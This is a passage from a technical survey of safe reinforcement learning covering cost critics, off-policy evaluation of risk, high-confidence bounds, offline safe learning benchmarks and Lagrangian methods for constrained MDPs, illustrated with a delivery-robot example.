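The uncertainty-weighted critic gave a higher reward than the plain critic in five tasks but a lower cost in only three, and its mean cost exceeded the limit in four. Many of the differences are small compared with the reported spread. In CarGoal2, for example, the costs were $5.65\pm2.00$ and $5.05\pm1.27$. The abstract's claim of about 40% fewer violations matches the comparison with an algorithm that ignores costs, whose mean cost in CarButton1 was 9.50.

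The conservative critic led to a higher cost than the plain one in four of the six tasks. This fits the complaint about flattening, since high estimates may not make a policy safer if they don't indicate which direction is safer. It could also mean that the conservative critic was poorly tuned for these tasks.

A more direct test compared each critic's map of estimated costs in CarGoal2 with the true hazards. The mean squared error of the slope was 0.58 for the plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for the uncertainty-weighted one. The conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, at 0.04 compared with 0.09 and 0.08 for the other two. It therefore distinguished safe areas from unsafe ones well, but its slope was a poor guide for moving between them.

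Much of the benefit seems to come from the refinement step. Without it, the uncertainty-weighted critic had a higher mean cost than the full version in all six tasks, and than the plain critic in five of them.

Gao and colleagues' algorithm, MICE, instead raises cost estimates near known hazards. It stores unsafe states from recent runs and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. A state's extra cost is the square root of the sum of its similarities to the ten nearest stored states. A stored state at distance $l$ contributes $0.001/(l^2+0.001)$ to the sum, so an identical state contributes 1 and one at distance 0.1 contributes about 0.09.

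The algorithm raises the weight on the extra cost when the critic's estimate is too low and lowers it when the estimate is too high. It judges this by using the observed costs of sampled runs in place of the true value, so the correction relies on the same kind of data as the plain average. The formula also multiplies the weight by $\gamma^n$ at the $n$th update, which makes the extra cost fade and allows the convergence proof. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 0.00004 by the thousandth update, so the formula taken literally would leave almost no correction for most of training.

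On eight simulated tasks, with six repetitions each, MICE had fewer violations than the standard algorithms and similar or better rewards. Its estimates were also much closer to the averages over 1,000 runs. Gao and colleagues then replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. A constant raises the estimates for safe and unsafe states alike, so it doesn't help the policy tell them apart.

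## Estimating the cost of a policy that has not been run

A designer can measure a policy's expected cost by running it, but running a dangerous policy does harm. Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that running an untested policy can be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates a policy's expected cost from existing runs of another policy.

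### Importance sampling

Suppose a logged policy $\beta$ produced the recorded runs and a designer wants the expected cost of a new policy $\pi$. Runs that are more likely under $\pi$ than under $\beta$ should count for more in the average. Importance sampling multiplies the cost of each run by the ratio of its two probabilities:

$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_\tau\Pr\nolimits_\beta(\tau)\,\frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_\beta(\tau)}\,C(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\tau)\,C(\tau)\big].$$

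Both probabilities include the chance of the starting state and of every transition. These factors are the same for both policies, so they cancel:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The estimate is therefore model-free, but it requires the action probabilities of the logged policy. A program can record these probabilities, but someone has to estimate them if a nurse or a driver chose the actions.

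Suppose the robot's logged policy takes the short corridor on 10% of trips, and the new policy would take it on 90%. A short trip has a weight of $0.9/0.1=9$ and a long trip a weight of $0.1/0.9=1/9$. In 1,000 logged trips, the robot took the short corridor 100 times, with 5 crashes, and the long one 900 times, with 18 crashes. The estimated risk of the new policy is

$$\frac{5\times9+18\times\tfrac19}{1000}=0.047.$$

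The true risk is $0.9\times0.0490+0.1\times0.0198=0.0461$. A plain average of the logged costs gives 0.023, which estimates the risk of the logged policy.

The estimate is unbiased, but it is this close to the true value partly by luck. Almost all of it comes from five crashes, which contribute 0.009 each, and its standard error is 0.020. With 1,000 trips under the new policy, the standard error would be 0.007. The same precision takes about nine times as many logged trips as trips under the new policy.

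A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. In the example, the sum and the number of runs are both 1,000 because exactly 10% of the logged trips were short. If 80 trips had been short, with 4 crashes, and 920 long, with 18 crashes, the ordinary estimate would be 0.038 and the weighted one 0.046, because the weighted version corrects for the shortage of short trips. Jiang and Li describe it as biased but with lower variance, and the bias disappears as the number of runs grows.

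(Researchers also use importance sampling to produce more failures in a simulator by changing the environment, but here only the policy differs.)

### Weights over long runs

The weight of a run is a product with one factor for each decision, so it can become very large. Suppose the robot passes through 20 doorways on each trip. Hurrying through a doorway carries a 1% chance of scraping the frame, at a cost of 1, and going slowly carries no risk. The logged policy hurries through each doorway independently with probability 1/2. The new policy always hurries, so its expected cost is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 per trip.

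Each hurried doorway contributes a factor of 2, and each slow one a factor of 0. A trip on which the robot hurried through every doorway has a weight of $2^{20}$, about a million, and every other trip has a weight of 0. The chance that 1,000 logged trips include such a trip is about 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of datasets, the estimated cost is exactly 0. If a dataset did contain one such trip, with one scrape on it, the estimate would be 1,049 scrapes per trip. These errors average to zero across datasets, but someone with only one dataset will usually underestimate the cost, which makes a dangerous policy look safe.

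One improvement is to weight each cost only by the decisions up to that step, since later actions cannot affect it. The scrapes at the first doorway then have a weight of 2 instead of a million. But only about one trip in a thousand matches the new policy for the first ten doorways, so the estimate typically misses most of the cost after the first few doorways. The change does not affect the weight of a crash that ends the run, because no decisions follow it.

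Small differences between policies also compound. If the new policy hurries 60% of the time and the logged one 50%, the mean square of the weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per decision. It reaches 2.2 after 20 decisions and about $10^{17}$ after 1,000. Jiang and Li warn that the variance can easily grow exponentially with the length of the run.

With continuous actions, the importance weight can have infinite variance even for a single decision. For example, if both policies draw a steering angle from a normal distribution, this happens when the new policy's variance is at least twice the logged policy's. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) therefore requires the weights to have finite variance, and gives an error bound that widens as the two policies differ more.

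### Fitted Q evaluation

The doorway data contain much more information than importance sampling uses. The robot hurried through each doorway on about 500 of the 1,000 trips, so the dataset should include about 100 scrapes from 10,000 hurried passages. What happens at a doorway does not depend on how the robot passed the previous ones, so a method that uses this Markov property can combine transitions from different trips.

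Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, propose a simple method of this kind called fitted Q evaluation. It starts with any estimate $Q_0$ and repeats two steps. First, for every recorded transition from state $s_i$ through action $a_i$ to state $s'_i$ at cost $c_i$, it computes the target

$$y_i=c_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s'_i)\,Q_{k-1}(s'_i,a').$$

Second, it fits a new function $Q_k$ to these targets by ordinary regression, for example with a neural network. After the last round, it averages the new policy's estimated cost over the starting states. The logged policy chose $a_i$, but the target is calculated as if the new policy chooses every later action. The method does not use the logged policy's action probabilities.

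If $Q_0$ is zero, $Q_k$ estimates the cost of the next $k$ steps. The long corridor therefore needs 20 rounds, and stopping after 5 would give a risk estimate of about 0.005 instead of 0.020. When the method is run to the end with a table of estimates, it gives 0.047 for the 1,000 corridor trips, the same as importance sampling. For the doorways, it estimates the expected cost of 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.02.

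Le and colleagues used fitted Q evaluation to learn policies under cost limits. Their algorithm learns a policy from the dataset, estimates its costs, adjusts the weight on each limited cost accordingly (a multiplier method) and repeats. It returns a random mixture of the policies it has found. They tested it on an 8-by-8 grid where falling into a hole cost 1 and ended the run. The dataset contained 5,000 runs of a policy that mixed random moves into the shortest path. The limit was 0.1, about three quarters of that policy's cost. In tests the learned policy always met the limit and reached the goal nearly as often as a policy trained by trial and error without any limit.

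A second experiment used a simulated racing car that chose among 12 actions from raw images. The algorithm had to learn from about 1,500 runs to drive fast while limiting both braking and distance from the centre of the lane. Each limit was 75% of the corresponding cost of a policy trained for speed alone. The policy broke the braking limit in the first few rounds of training and then met both limits. Le and colleagues also compared methods of estimating cost on random subsets of the data. Fitted Q evaluation was about as accurate as the best alternatives on the grid, and in the car experiment it was much more accurate than importance sampling and its variants.

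The algorithm evaluates each policy on the same data it used to learn that policy, so it may favour policies whose costs happen to look low in those data. Le and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error, but at a discount factor of 0.99 the bound multiplies the regression error by about 1,000. It also grows with the mismatch between the logged data and the states and actions that other policies would visit.

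### Correcting a critic with logged runs

A cost critic fitted by regression has a bias that is hard to measure, while importance sampling has none but varies widely. Jiang and Li combine the two in a doubly robust estimator. With $\rho_t=\pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\beta(a_t\mid s_t)$, and $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ for the critic's estimates, they compute for each run

$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\big(c_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

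working back from the end, where $D$ is 0. The estimate for the run is $D_0$. It starts from the critic's prediction and adds a weighted correction for the errors that show up in the logged run. It is unbiased for any critic that does not depend on those runs, provided the action probabilities are correct. The name comes from the case in which both the critic and the action probabilities are estimates. It is then enough, with plenty of data, for either to be right.

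Suppose a critic estimates the risk at 4% in the short corridor and 2.5% in the long one. Its estimate for the new policy is then $0.9\times0.04+0.1\times0.025=0.0385$. The logged trips had one more crash than predicted in the short corridor, which adds $9/1000$ to the estimate, and 4.5 fewer in the long one, which subtracts $0.5/1000$. The corrected estimate is 0.047.

For rare harms the gain can be small. Even a perfect critic would reduce the variance for the corridors by only about 4% compared with importance sampling, because an accurate prediction of 4.9% is still far from an outcome of 0 or 1. In the doorway example, a perfect critic would leave a standard error of about 4.6 on a true cost of 0.2. This agrees with Jiang and Li's analysis, in which the estimator removes variance due to the choice of actions but not to chance events in the process. The estimator can do much better where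 outcomes are more predictable. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, report that their extension often reduces the mean squared error by orders of magnitude compared with existing methods.

### Reweighting visits instead of runs

The occupancy measure offers another way to avoid products of ratios. Since the expected cost is a sum over states and actions,

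$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d_\beta(s,a)\,\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_\beta(s,a)}\,c(s,a),$$

one can weight each recorded cost by how much more often the new policy would visit that state and action. In the doorway example this ratio is 2 for every hurried passage, however many came before it. With 100 scrapes in 1,000 trips, the estimate is $100\times2/1000=0.2$.

The ratio is easy to find there because the robot reaches every doorway under both policies. In general, the new policy also changes which states the robot reaches, so the ratio of visits is unknown. DICE algorithms estimate it from the data, using the linear equations that occupancy measures satisfy. The estimate has a regression error like the one in fitted Q evaluation, and it fails in the same way if the state omits relevant information.

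### When the logs lack the new policy's actions

All these methods assume coverage, meaning that the logged policy sometimes took the actions the new policy would take. For importance sampling, $\beta(a\mid s)$ must be positive wherever $\pi(a\mid s)$ is. If the logged robot never took the short corridor, and crashed 20 times in 1,000 long trips, the true risk of the new policy would still be 0.0461.

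Each long trip has a weight of $0.1/1$, so importance sampling gives $20\times0.1/1000=0.002$, which in effect assigns zero cost to everything missing from the data. Reweighting visits gives the same result. Weighted importance sampling gives 0.020, as if the short corridor were as safe as the long one. Fitted Q evaluation and the doubly robust estimator both give $0.002+0.9q$, where $q$ is the critic's prediction for the short corridor. The logged runs contain no data that could correct this prediction.

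One easily checked symptom is a low average weight, which should be about 1 and here is 0.1. A low average can also mean that the dataset is too small, as it usually would be with the doorways. Fitted Q evaluation produces no such warning sign.

Fitted Q evaluation and visit reweighting only need the data to contain individual actions in individual states, whereas importance sampling needs whole sequences of actions. This advantage disappears if reaching a state requires a particular sequence. Le and colleagues mention a combination lock, where a policy that presses buttons at random almost never reaches the later positions. Fitted Q evaluation then also needs exponentially many runs.

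A dataset can cover a policy's actions and still contain no examples of cost. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies datasets with no unsafe examples, from which a cost critic can learn only to predict zero cost. The paper supplements the data with a description of the constraint. This seems unavoidable, because there is no way to tell from the data alone whether an action is safe or has simply not led to a cost yet.

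Coverage also does not help if the logs omit the reason for an action. If the operators sent the robot down the short corridor only when the floor was dry, without recording the floor's condition, the logged crash rate would be too low for a policy that uses the corridor whether the floor is wet or dry.

### High-confidence bounds

An estimate of 0.047 with a standard error of 0.020 is weak evidence that the risk is under 5%. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced a method for computing a lower confidence bound on a policy's expected return. The designer needs an upper bound for costs, a number that the expected cost exceeds with at most a chosen probability $\delta$. The table gives 95% upper confidence bounds on the new policy's risk, computed from the 1,000 corridor trips.

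| Method | What the margin depends on | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Cantelli's inequality | Mean square of the weights | 0.44 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | Largest possible weighted cost (9) | 0.40 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | Largest weighted cost and observed variance | 0.18 |
| Normal approximation | Observed variance | 0.08 |

*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* uses the first of these. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020), which deals with one-step decisions, uses the third. Unlike the first three, the normal approximation does not hold for every number of runs, and it is doubtful here because almost all the variance comes from five crashes. Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use the normal approximation instead.

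In long runs, the largest possible weight is so large that the second and third bounds are useless. Thomas and colleagues handle this by truncating weighted returns at an upper threshold. If returns cannot be negative, truncation can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true average. The same truncation would be unsafe for costs, because an upper bound on the truncated average could lie below the true average cost. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) obtains upper bounds by negating the variable, applying the lower bound and negating the result. With this method, any truncation must only be able to raise the original variable's average.

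When the cost is 0 or 1, a designer can keep the original method by finding a lower bound on the probability of a safe run and subtracting it from 1. This gives an upper bound of 0.35 for the corridors, which is looser than the 0.18 in the table, but the bound is high rather than low when the logs lack relevant trips. If the logs contain no trip on which the robot hurried through every doorway, the weighted share of safe trips is 0, and the upper bound on the risk of a scrape is 1. If the logged robot never took the short corridor, the bound is above 0.90, whereas the plain estimate is 0.002.

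Exact bounds of this type require a lot of data. According to *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), a tight bound from the method of Thomas and colleagues can require ten million runs. In the paper's comparison, that bound stayed close to zero at every sample size, while the relative lower bound from the paper's own method rose to 0.85. The paper's method assumes that similar states and actions have similar values, which may not hold at the edge of a hazard. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) also obtains tighter bounds by assuming that the true value function belongs to a chosen class of functions.

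Another option is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the logged runs and uses the spread of the resulting estimates to set approximate bounds. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that such bounds can need a tenth as much data as exact ones. But if the logs contain no crashes, the resamples won't either, so the bootstrap, like the ordinary standard error, gives zero uncertainty.

### Accepting a new policy only if its bound passes

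Safe policy improvement uses a high-confidence upper bound on a new policy's expected cost to decide whether to replace the old one. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user choose a minimum performance and an error probability $\delta$. Their algorithm returns a policy that performs worse than the minimum with probability at most $\delta$. In terms of cost, it accepts a new policy only if the upper bound is within the limit, and otherwise keeps the old one.

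With a 5% limit, the robot's new policy would pass on its estimated risk of 4.7% but fail on the empirical Bernstein bound of 18%. Its true risk of 4.6% is within the limit, but proving this would take about 230,000 logged trips. Requiring the bound to be below the limit therefore rejects many good policies in order to exclude bad ones. Jiang and Li found that using the doubly robust estimator in a rule of this kind let the learner accept good policies more readily without making it less safe against bad ones.

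The runs used to test a policy must be separate from those used to produce it. Otherwise the chosen policy's estimated cost tends to be too low, just as a critic's estimate tends to be too low for the action with the lowest estimated cost. The usual remedy is to choose a candidate policy with one part of the dataset and compute the bound on its cost with the other.

Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. The paper originally bounded the probability of accepting a bad policy over $k$ rounds by $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to $k\delta$. With $\delta=5\%$ and ten rounds, the bound rises from 10% to 50%. Improving in small steps still helps because it keeps the weights low. If the robot first moves from 10% short trips to 20%, the largest weight is 2 instead of 9.

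Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, apply the idea to separate safety requirements, each with its own indicator cost and limit. In their example, a cart balancing a pole has to pass beneath an obstacle, so the pole must tilt without falling. They treat safety as a property of the learning algorithm, which must be unlikely to return a policy that performs worse than the threshold.

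### Learning under a cost limit from a fixed dataset

In offline safe reinforcement learning, the learner has to use only logged runs to find a good policy that stays within a cost limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives a common formulation, which maximises expected reward while limiting expected cost and how far the new policy may depart from the logged one. The second limit keeps the policy where the data can support an estimate. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the cost limit with a requirement that expected cost be zero.

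Many recent papers use DSRL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots and cars. They report cost as a multiple of the limit, averaged over three limits, so a value above 1 means that the policy is over the limit on average. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared ten methods on 34 tasks. The table gives the mean cost of six of them, with mean reward in brackets. (The last column is a count from their results.)

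| Method | SafetyGym | BulletSafetyGym | MetaDrive | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all runs | 3.40 (0.55) | 3.36 (0.64) | 2.06 (0.42) | 27 |
| Imitation of safe runs only | 0.74 (0.40) | 0.82 (0.52) | 0.58 (0.18) | 6 |
| COptiDICE | 2.91 (0.45) | 2.55 (0.54) | 2.77 (0.58) | 26 |
| CDT | 1.09 (0.55) | 0.77 (0.61) | 0.95 (0.40) | 11 |
| TraC | 0.93 (0.46) | 0.56 (0.61) | 0.54 (0.53) | 4 |
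| RCDT | 0.95 (0.59) | 0.68 (0.63) | 0.71 (0.69) | 5 |

COptiDICE reweights visits to states and actions under an explicit limit on expected cost, but it exceeded the limit almost as often as plain imitation. TraC sorts the logged runs into desirable and undesirable ones and learns to imitate the first group. CDT predicts the next action from the recent history and from a requested reward and cost. RCDT, which Bai and colleagues propose, adds a cost penalty, reward estimates and heavier weights for runs with high reward and low cost. It had the highest mean reward of the methods that stayed within the limit on average. But it exceeded the limit in five tasks, reaching 2.46 times the limit in the worst. Imitating only the safe runs was nearly as safe.

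Bai and colleagues also analyse when a policy like CDT delivers the cost requested of it. In a nearly deterministic process, their bound on the discrepancy is proportional to

$$\varepsilon\Big(\frac1{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step departs from its usual outcome, $H$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ is the smallest probability, from any starting state, that a logged run has the requested reward and cost. Asking for a high reward and a low cost is thus unreliable if few logged runs achieved both. As printed, the theorem limits only how far the cost can fall below the request, whereas safety requires a limit on how far it can rise above it.

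Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, take a different approach. Their method, BCRL, first learns $Q^*_C(s,a)$, the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It then gives the policy a budget $\delta$ and allows only actions with $Q^*_C(s,a)\le\delta$. In a process with chance events, subtracting each cost from the budget does not guarantee that an allowed action will remain. They therefore update the budget by

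$$\delta'=V^*_C(s')+\frac{\delta-Q^*_C(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

which is the lowest achievable expected cost from the next state plus whatever the last action left unused. They prove that any policy restricted in this way keeps its expected cost within the original limit, if $Q^*_C$ is exact. The restriction can be stricter than necessary, as they acknowledge. With a 3% limit, it would never allow the robot to take the short corridor, although the best policy takes it on 35% of trips.

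Across the 38 DSRL tasks, BCRL had a mean cost of 0.57 in SafetyGym, 0.67 in BulletSafetyGym and 0.81 in MetaDrive, with mean rewards of 0.38, 0.58 and 0.69. Results on some tasks varied much more than these averages suggest. In PointButton1, the mean cost was 0.79 with a spread of 2.10, so some results must have been well over the limit. Scores also differ between papers. CDT's mean cost on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks was 0.77 in Bai and colleagues' comparison, which is within the limit, but 1.04 in Brahmanage and Kumar's, which is over it.

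Brahmanage and Kumar also trained policies on records of ships in the Singapore Strait, where learning by trial and error is impossible. BCRL completed 88% of its journeys, compared with 73% for the next best method. It came too close to other vessels at a rate of 0.26, slightly below the human crews' 0.30. The other methods had lower rates, between 0.11 and 0.23, but the method with the lowest rate never completed a journey.

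In the DSRL comparisons, researchers measured the cost of each finished policy by running it in the simulator. Brahmanage and Kumar ran 20 episodes at a time. Someone with only a fixed dataset cannot do this and has only an off-policy estimate or bound before the first real run. The benchmark scores do not show how accurate that estimate or bound would have been.

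## Keeping expected cost under a limit

A designer who can estimate a policy's expected cost can look for the policy with the highest reward among those whose cost stays within a limit $\ell$. This is the problem of a constrained MDP:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\ell,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected cumulative reward. A linear programme solves it exactly if the designer knows the transition probabilities and the process has few enough states. Learning algorithms instead adjust a penalty for cost, restrict each change to the policy or filter its actions, and their guarantees are weaker.

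### The linear programme

Reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so the unknowns can be the expected numbers of visits $d(s,a)$ instead of the policy:

$$\max_{d\ge0}\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le\ell,$$

$$\sum_a d(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\quad\text{for every }s'.$$

The second line restricts the search to visits that some policy could produce. The solution gives the policy, since $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the share of visits to $s$ on which the decision-maker takes action $a$. Kallenberg used linear programming for such problems in 1983, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is a standard reference on the theory.

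The delivery robot chooses its corridor only at the start, so its programme has one unknown, the share $q$ of trips through the short corridor. A trip takes $19.8-14.9q$ steps on average and has a crash probability of $0.0198+0.0292q$. With a limit of 0.03, the best choice is $q=0.35$, which averages 14.6 steps. The only deterministic policy within the limit always takes the long corridor and averages 19.8 steps, so randomising saves 5.2 steps per trip on average.

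The best policy needs little randomisation in general. A linear programme has a best solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow, and a policy at a corner uses one action per visited state, plus at most one more for each cost limit. With one limit, the best policy therefore randomises in at most one state, between two actions. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a 1996 result by Feinberg and Shwartz that shows this for equal discount factors. If reward and cost have different discount factors, the best policy may also need to depend on time.

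The limit then holds only on average over the robot's random choice. If the robot enters the short corridor, its chance of crashing on that trip is 4.9%. Geibel and Wysotzki exclude randomised policies, partly to keep the controller's behaviour predictable. They also require the limit to hold from every starting state of interest, not just on average.

The programme has one unknown for each state and action, which rules it out for many problems. In the version of the tank task where the state contains all past outflows, each step offers 21 settings, and there are about $7\times10^{19}$ possible histories by the last step.

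### Replacing the limit with a penalty

A model-free learner can replace the limit with an adjustable penalty $\lambda\ge0$ per unit of cost. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-\ell\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda\ell$ is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r-\lambda c$. If a policy meets the limit, its expected cost is at most $\ell$, so $L$ is at least as high as the policy's reward. The maximum of $L$ over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best reward within the limit. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimises this bound.

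For the robot, with a reward of $-1$ per step, the values are as follows.

| Multiplier $\lambda$ | $L$, short corridor | $L$, long corridor | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.9 | −19.8 | −4.9 |
| 400 | −12.5 | −15.7 | −12.5 |
| 511 | −14.6 | −14.6 | −14.6 |
| 600 | −16.3 | −13.7 | −13.7 |

The lowest bound, $-14.6$, equals the reward of the best mixture. It occurs at a penalty of 511 steps per crash, where the corridors tie. This penalty is the 14.9 steps that the short corridor saves divided by the 0.0292 that it adds to the crash probability. (Ignoring the fact that crashes cut some trips short gives a saving of 15 steps and a penalty of 514.) At any other penalty, one corridor is strictly better.

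The primal-dual algorithm searches for the policy and the multiplier together:

1. Start with $\lambda=0$ and any policy.
2. Improve the policy for the reward $r-\lambda c$ with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Run the policy and estimate its expected cost $\hat J_c$.
4. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_c-\ell)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and return to step 2.

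Suppose that $\eta=1000$, the cost estimates are exact and step 2 always finds the best policy. The robot starts by using the short corridor, and $\lambda$ rises by 19 per round. After 27 rounds $\lambda$ passes 511, and the robot switches to the long corridor, where $\lambda$ falls by about 10 per round. The robot then switches back and forth, using the short corridor in about 35% of rounds. Its average over rounds is optimal, though its policy in any single round is not.

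### When the duality gap is zero

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest upper bound and the best reward within the limit. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). The result also covers continuous states and actions.

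The proof relies on averaging occupancy measures, because expected reward and cost are not convex functions of a policy's action probabilities. If one policy is best for a limit of 2% and another for a limit of 4%, some policy has the average of their occupancy measures. It meets a limit of 3% and has the average of their rewards. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, as strong duality requires. The multiplier is the slope of this function. For the robot, each percentage point added to the limit saves 5.1 steps per trip.

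The theorem applies to the full set of randomised policies. If the robot could use only deterministic policies, its best reward within the limit would be $-19.8$ and the gap would be 5.2 steps.

Neural networks can also represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues consider networks that can match any policy's action probabilities to within $\varepsilon$, summed over actions. The gap is then at most

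$$\big(B_0+\lambda_\varepsilon B\big)\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ are the largest possible reward and cost of a step and $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. They conclude that using a network has almost no price. That depends on a very small $\varepsilon$. For the robot with a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is infinite if $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.00012, because no policy can meet the stricter limit. At 0.0001 it still permits a gap of more than 4 steps per trip. Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that most networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network could not represent "steer left half the time and right half the time" around an obstacle.

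In a test of the algorithm on a grid, the shortest route to a goal crossed an unsafe bridge, which the policy had to avoid with 99% probability. Finding the best policy exactly for each multiplier effectively eliminated the gap. With a single step of policy improvement per round, the gap shrank more slowly, but the learner still ended up using the safe bridge. With the coarsest representation of the grid, the learner could not find a successful policy.

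A duality gap can also appear if the designer knows the transition probabilities only to within a range and wants a policy that works in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap that disappears when the probabilities are known exactly. The transition probabilities that are worst for reward can differ from those that are worst for cost, so a single occupancy measure no longer determines both worst-case values.

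### Why the multiplier oscillates

One cause of oscillation is that policies tie at the best multiplier. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that moves among three places. From the base it must go to one of two sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss achieves this. But if the base earns a reward of 1 and each site earns its multiplier, the best policy is to stay forever at the site with the higher multiplier if that multiplier is above 1. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the base as often as it can. If both equal 1, all policies earn the same reward.

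Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the switching sequence of policies still meets the requirements in the long run, with an average reward close to the best possible. They assume that the learner finds the best policy for each multiplier, and their proof gives no guarantee for the policy in use when training stops.

One remedy is to store every policy from training and pick one at random for each run, as Le and colleagues did with their fixed datasets. Storing thousands of large networks is impractical, however. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a single policy that takes the multiplier as part of the state, and keep updating the multiplier after training. If the delivery robot updated its multiplier after every trip with $\eta=1000$, a crash would add 970 and a safe trip would subtract 30. After a crash, the robot would use the long corridor for at least 16 trips. In a test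 of this method, a robot had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, and it met every requirement in all 100 repetitions.

The second cause is delay. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the multiplier adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. When the cost comes back down to the limit, the multiplier is at its peak, so the policy keeps getting more cautious. The multiplier falls only while the cost is below the limit, and by the time it is low enough, the cost is rising again. In the three-place example, a learner that improved its policy gradually took about 8,000 rounds to switch after the multiplier passed 1.

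Platt and Barr analysed this behaviour in 1988. Let $x$ be a single policy parameter, $f(x)=-J_r$ and $g(x)=J_c-\ell$, with dots for rates of change during training. If the learner follows the slope of the Lagrangian, then

$$\ddot x+(f''+\lambda g'')\,\dot x+\eta\,g\,g'=0,$$

which is the equation of a mass on a spring. The middle term is the friction. If $x$ is the robot's probability of taking the short corridor, $f$ and $g$ are straight lines and their second derivatives are zero. There is no friction, so $x$ swings around 0.35 indefinitely.

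### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues add friction by changing the update. Let $\Delta_k$ be the amount by which the estimated cost $J_k$ exceeds the limit in round $k$. Their proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule is

$$I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+\Delta_k),\qquad\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\Delta_k+K_I I_k+K_D\max(0,\,J_k-J_{k-1})\big).$$

The integral term is the ordinary multiplier update. The proportional term responds immediately to the current violation and adds $K_P(g')^2$ to the friction in the equation above, so the robot's probability settles at 0.35 in that simplified model. The derivative term responds when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit.

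They tested the rule in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues released in 2019. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged one with 12 joints, and incur a cost when they touch hazards on the way to a goal. With integral control alone, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most tasks. Raising $K_I$ removed the oscillation, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and rewards fell. Adding proportional control kept rewards high, and it reduced total violations during training in all four tasks they examined closely as long as $K_I$ was below 0.1. The derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

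The right size for the multiplier also depends on the units of reward. If the robot lost 10 points per step instead of 1, the tie would be at a multiplier of 5,110, and the same controller settings would respond ten times too weakly. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost's contribution to each policy update to match the reward's. With this correction, training in one task was nearly identical whether they multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

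### Starting from the lowest risk

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm approaches the limit from the other side. It puts the weight on the value $V$ instead of the risk $\rho$, and maximises

$$\xi V^\pi(x)-\rho^\pi(x).$$

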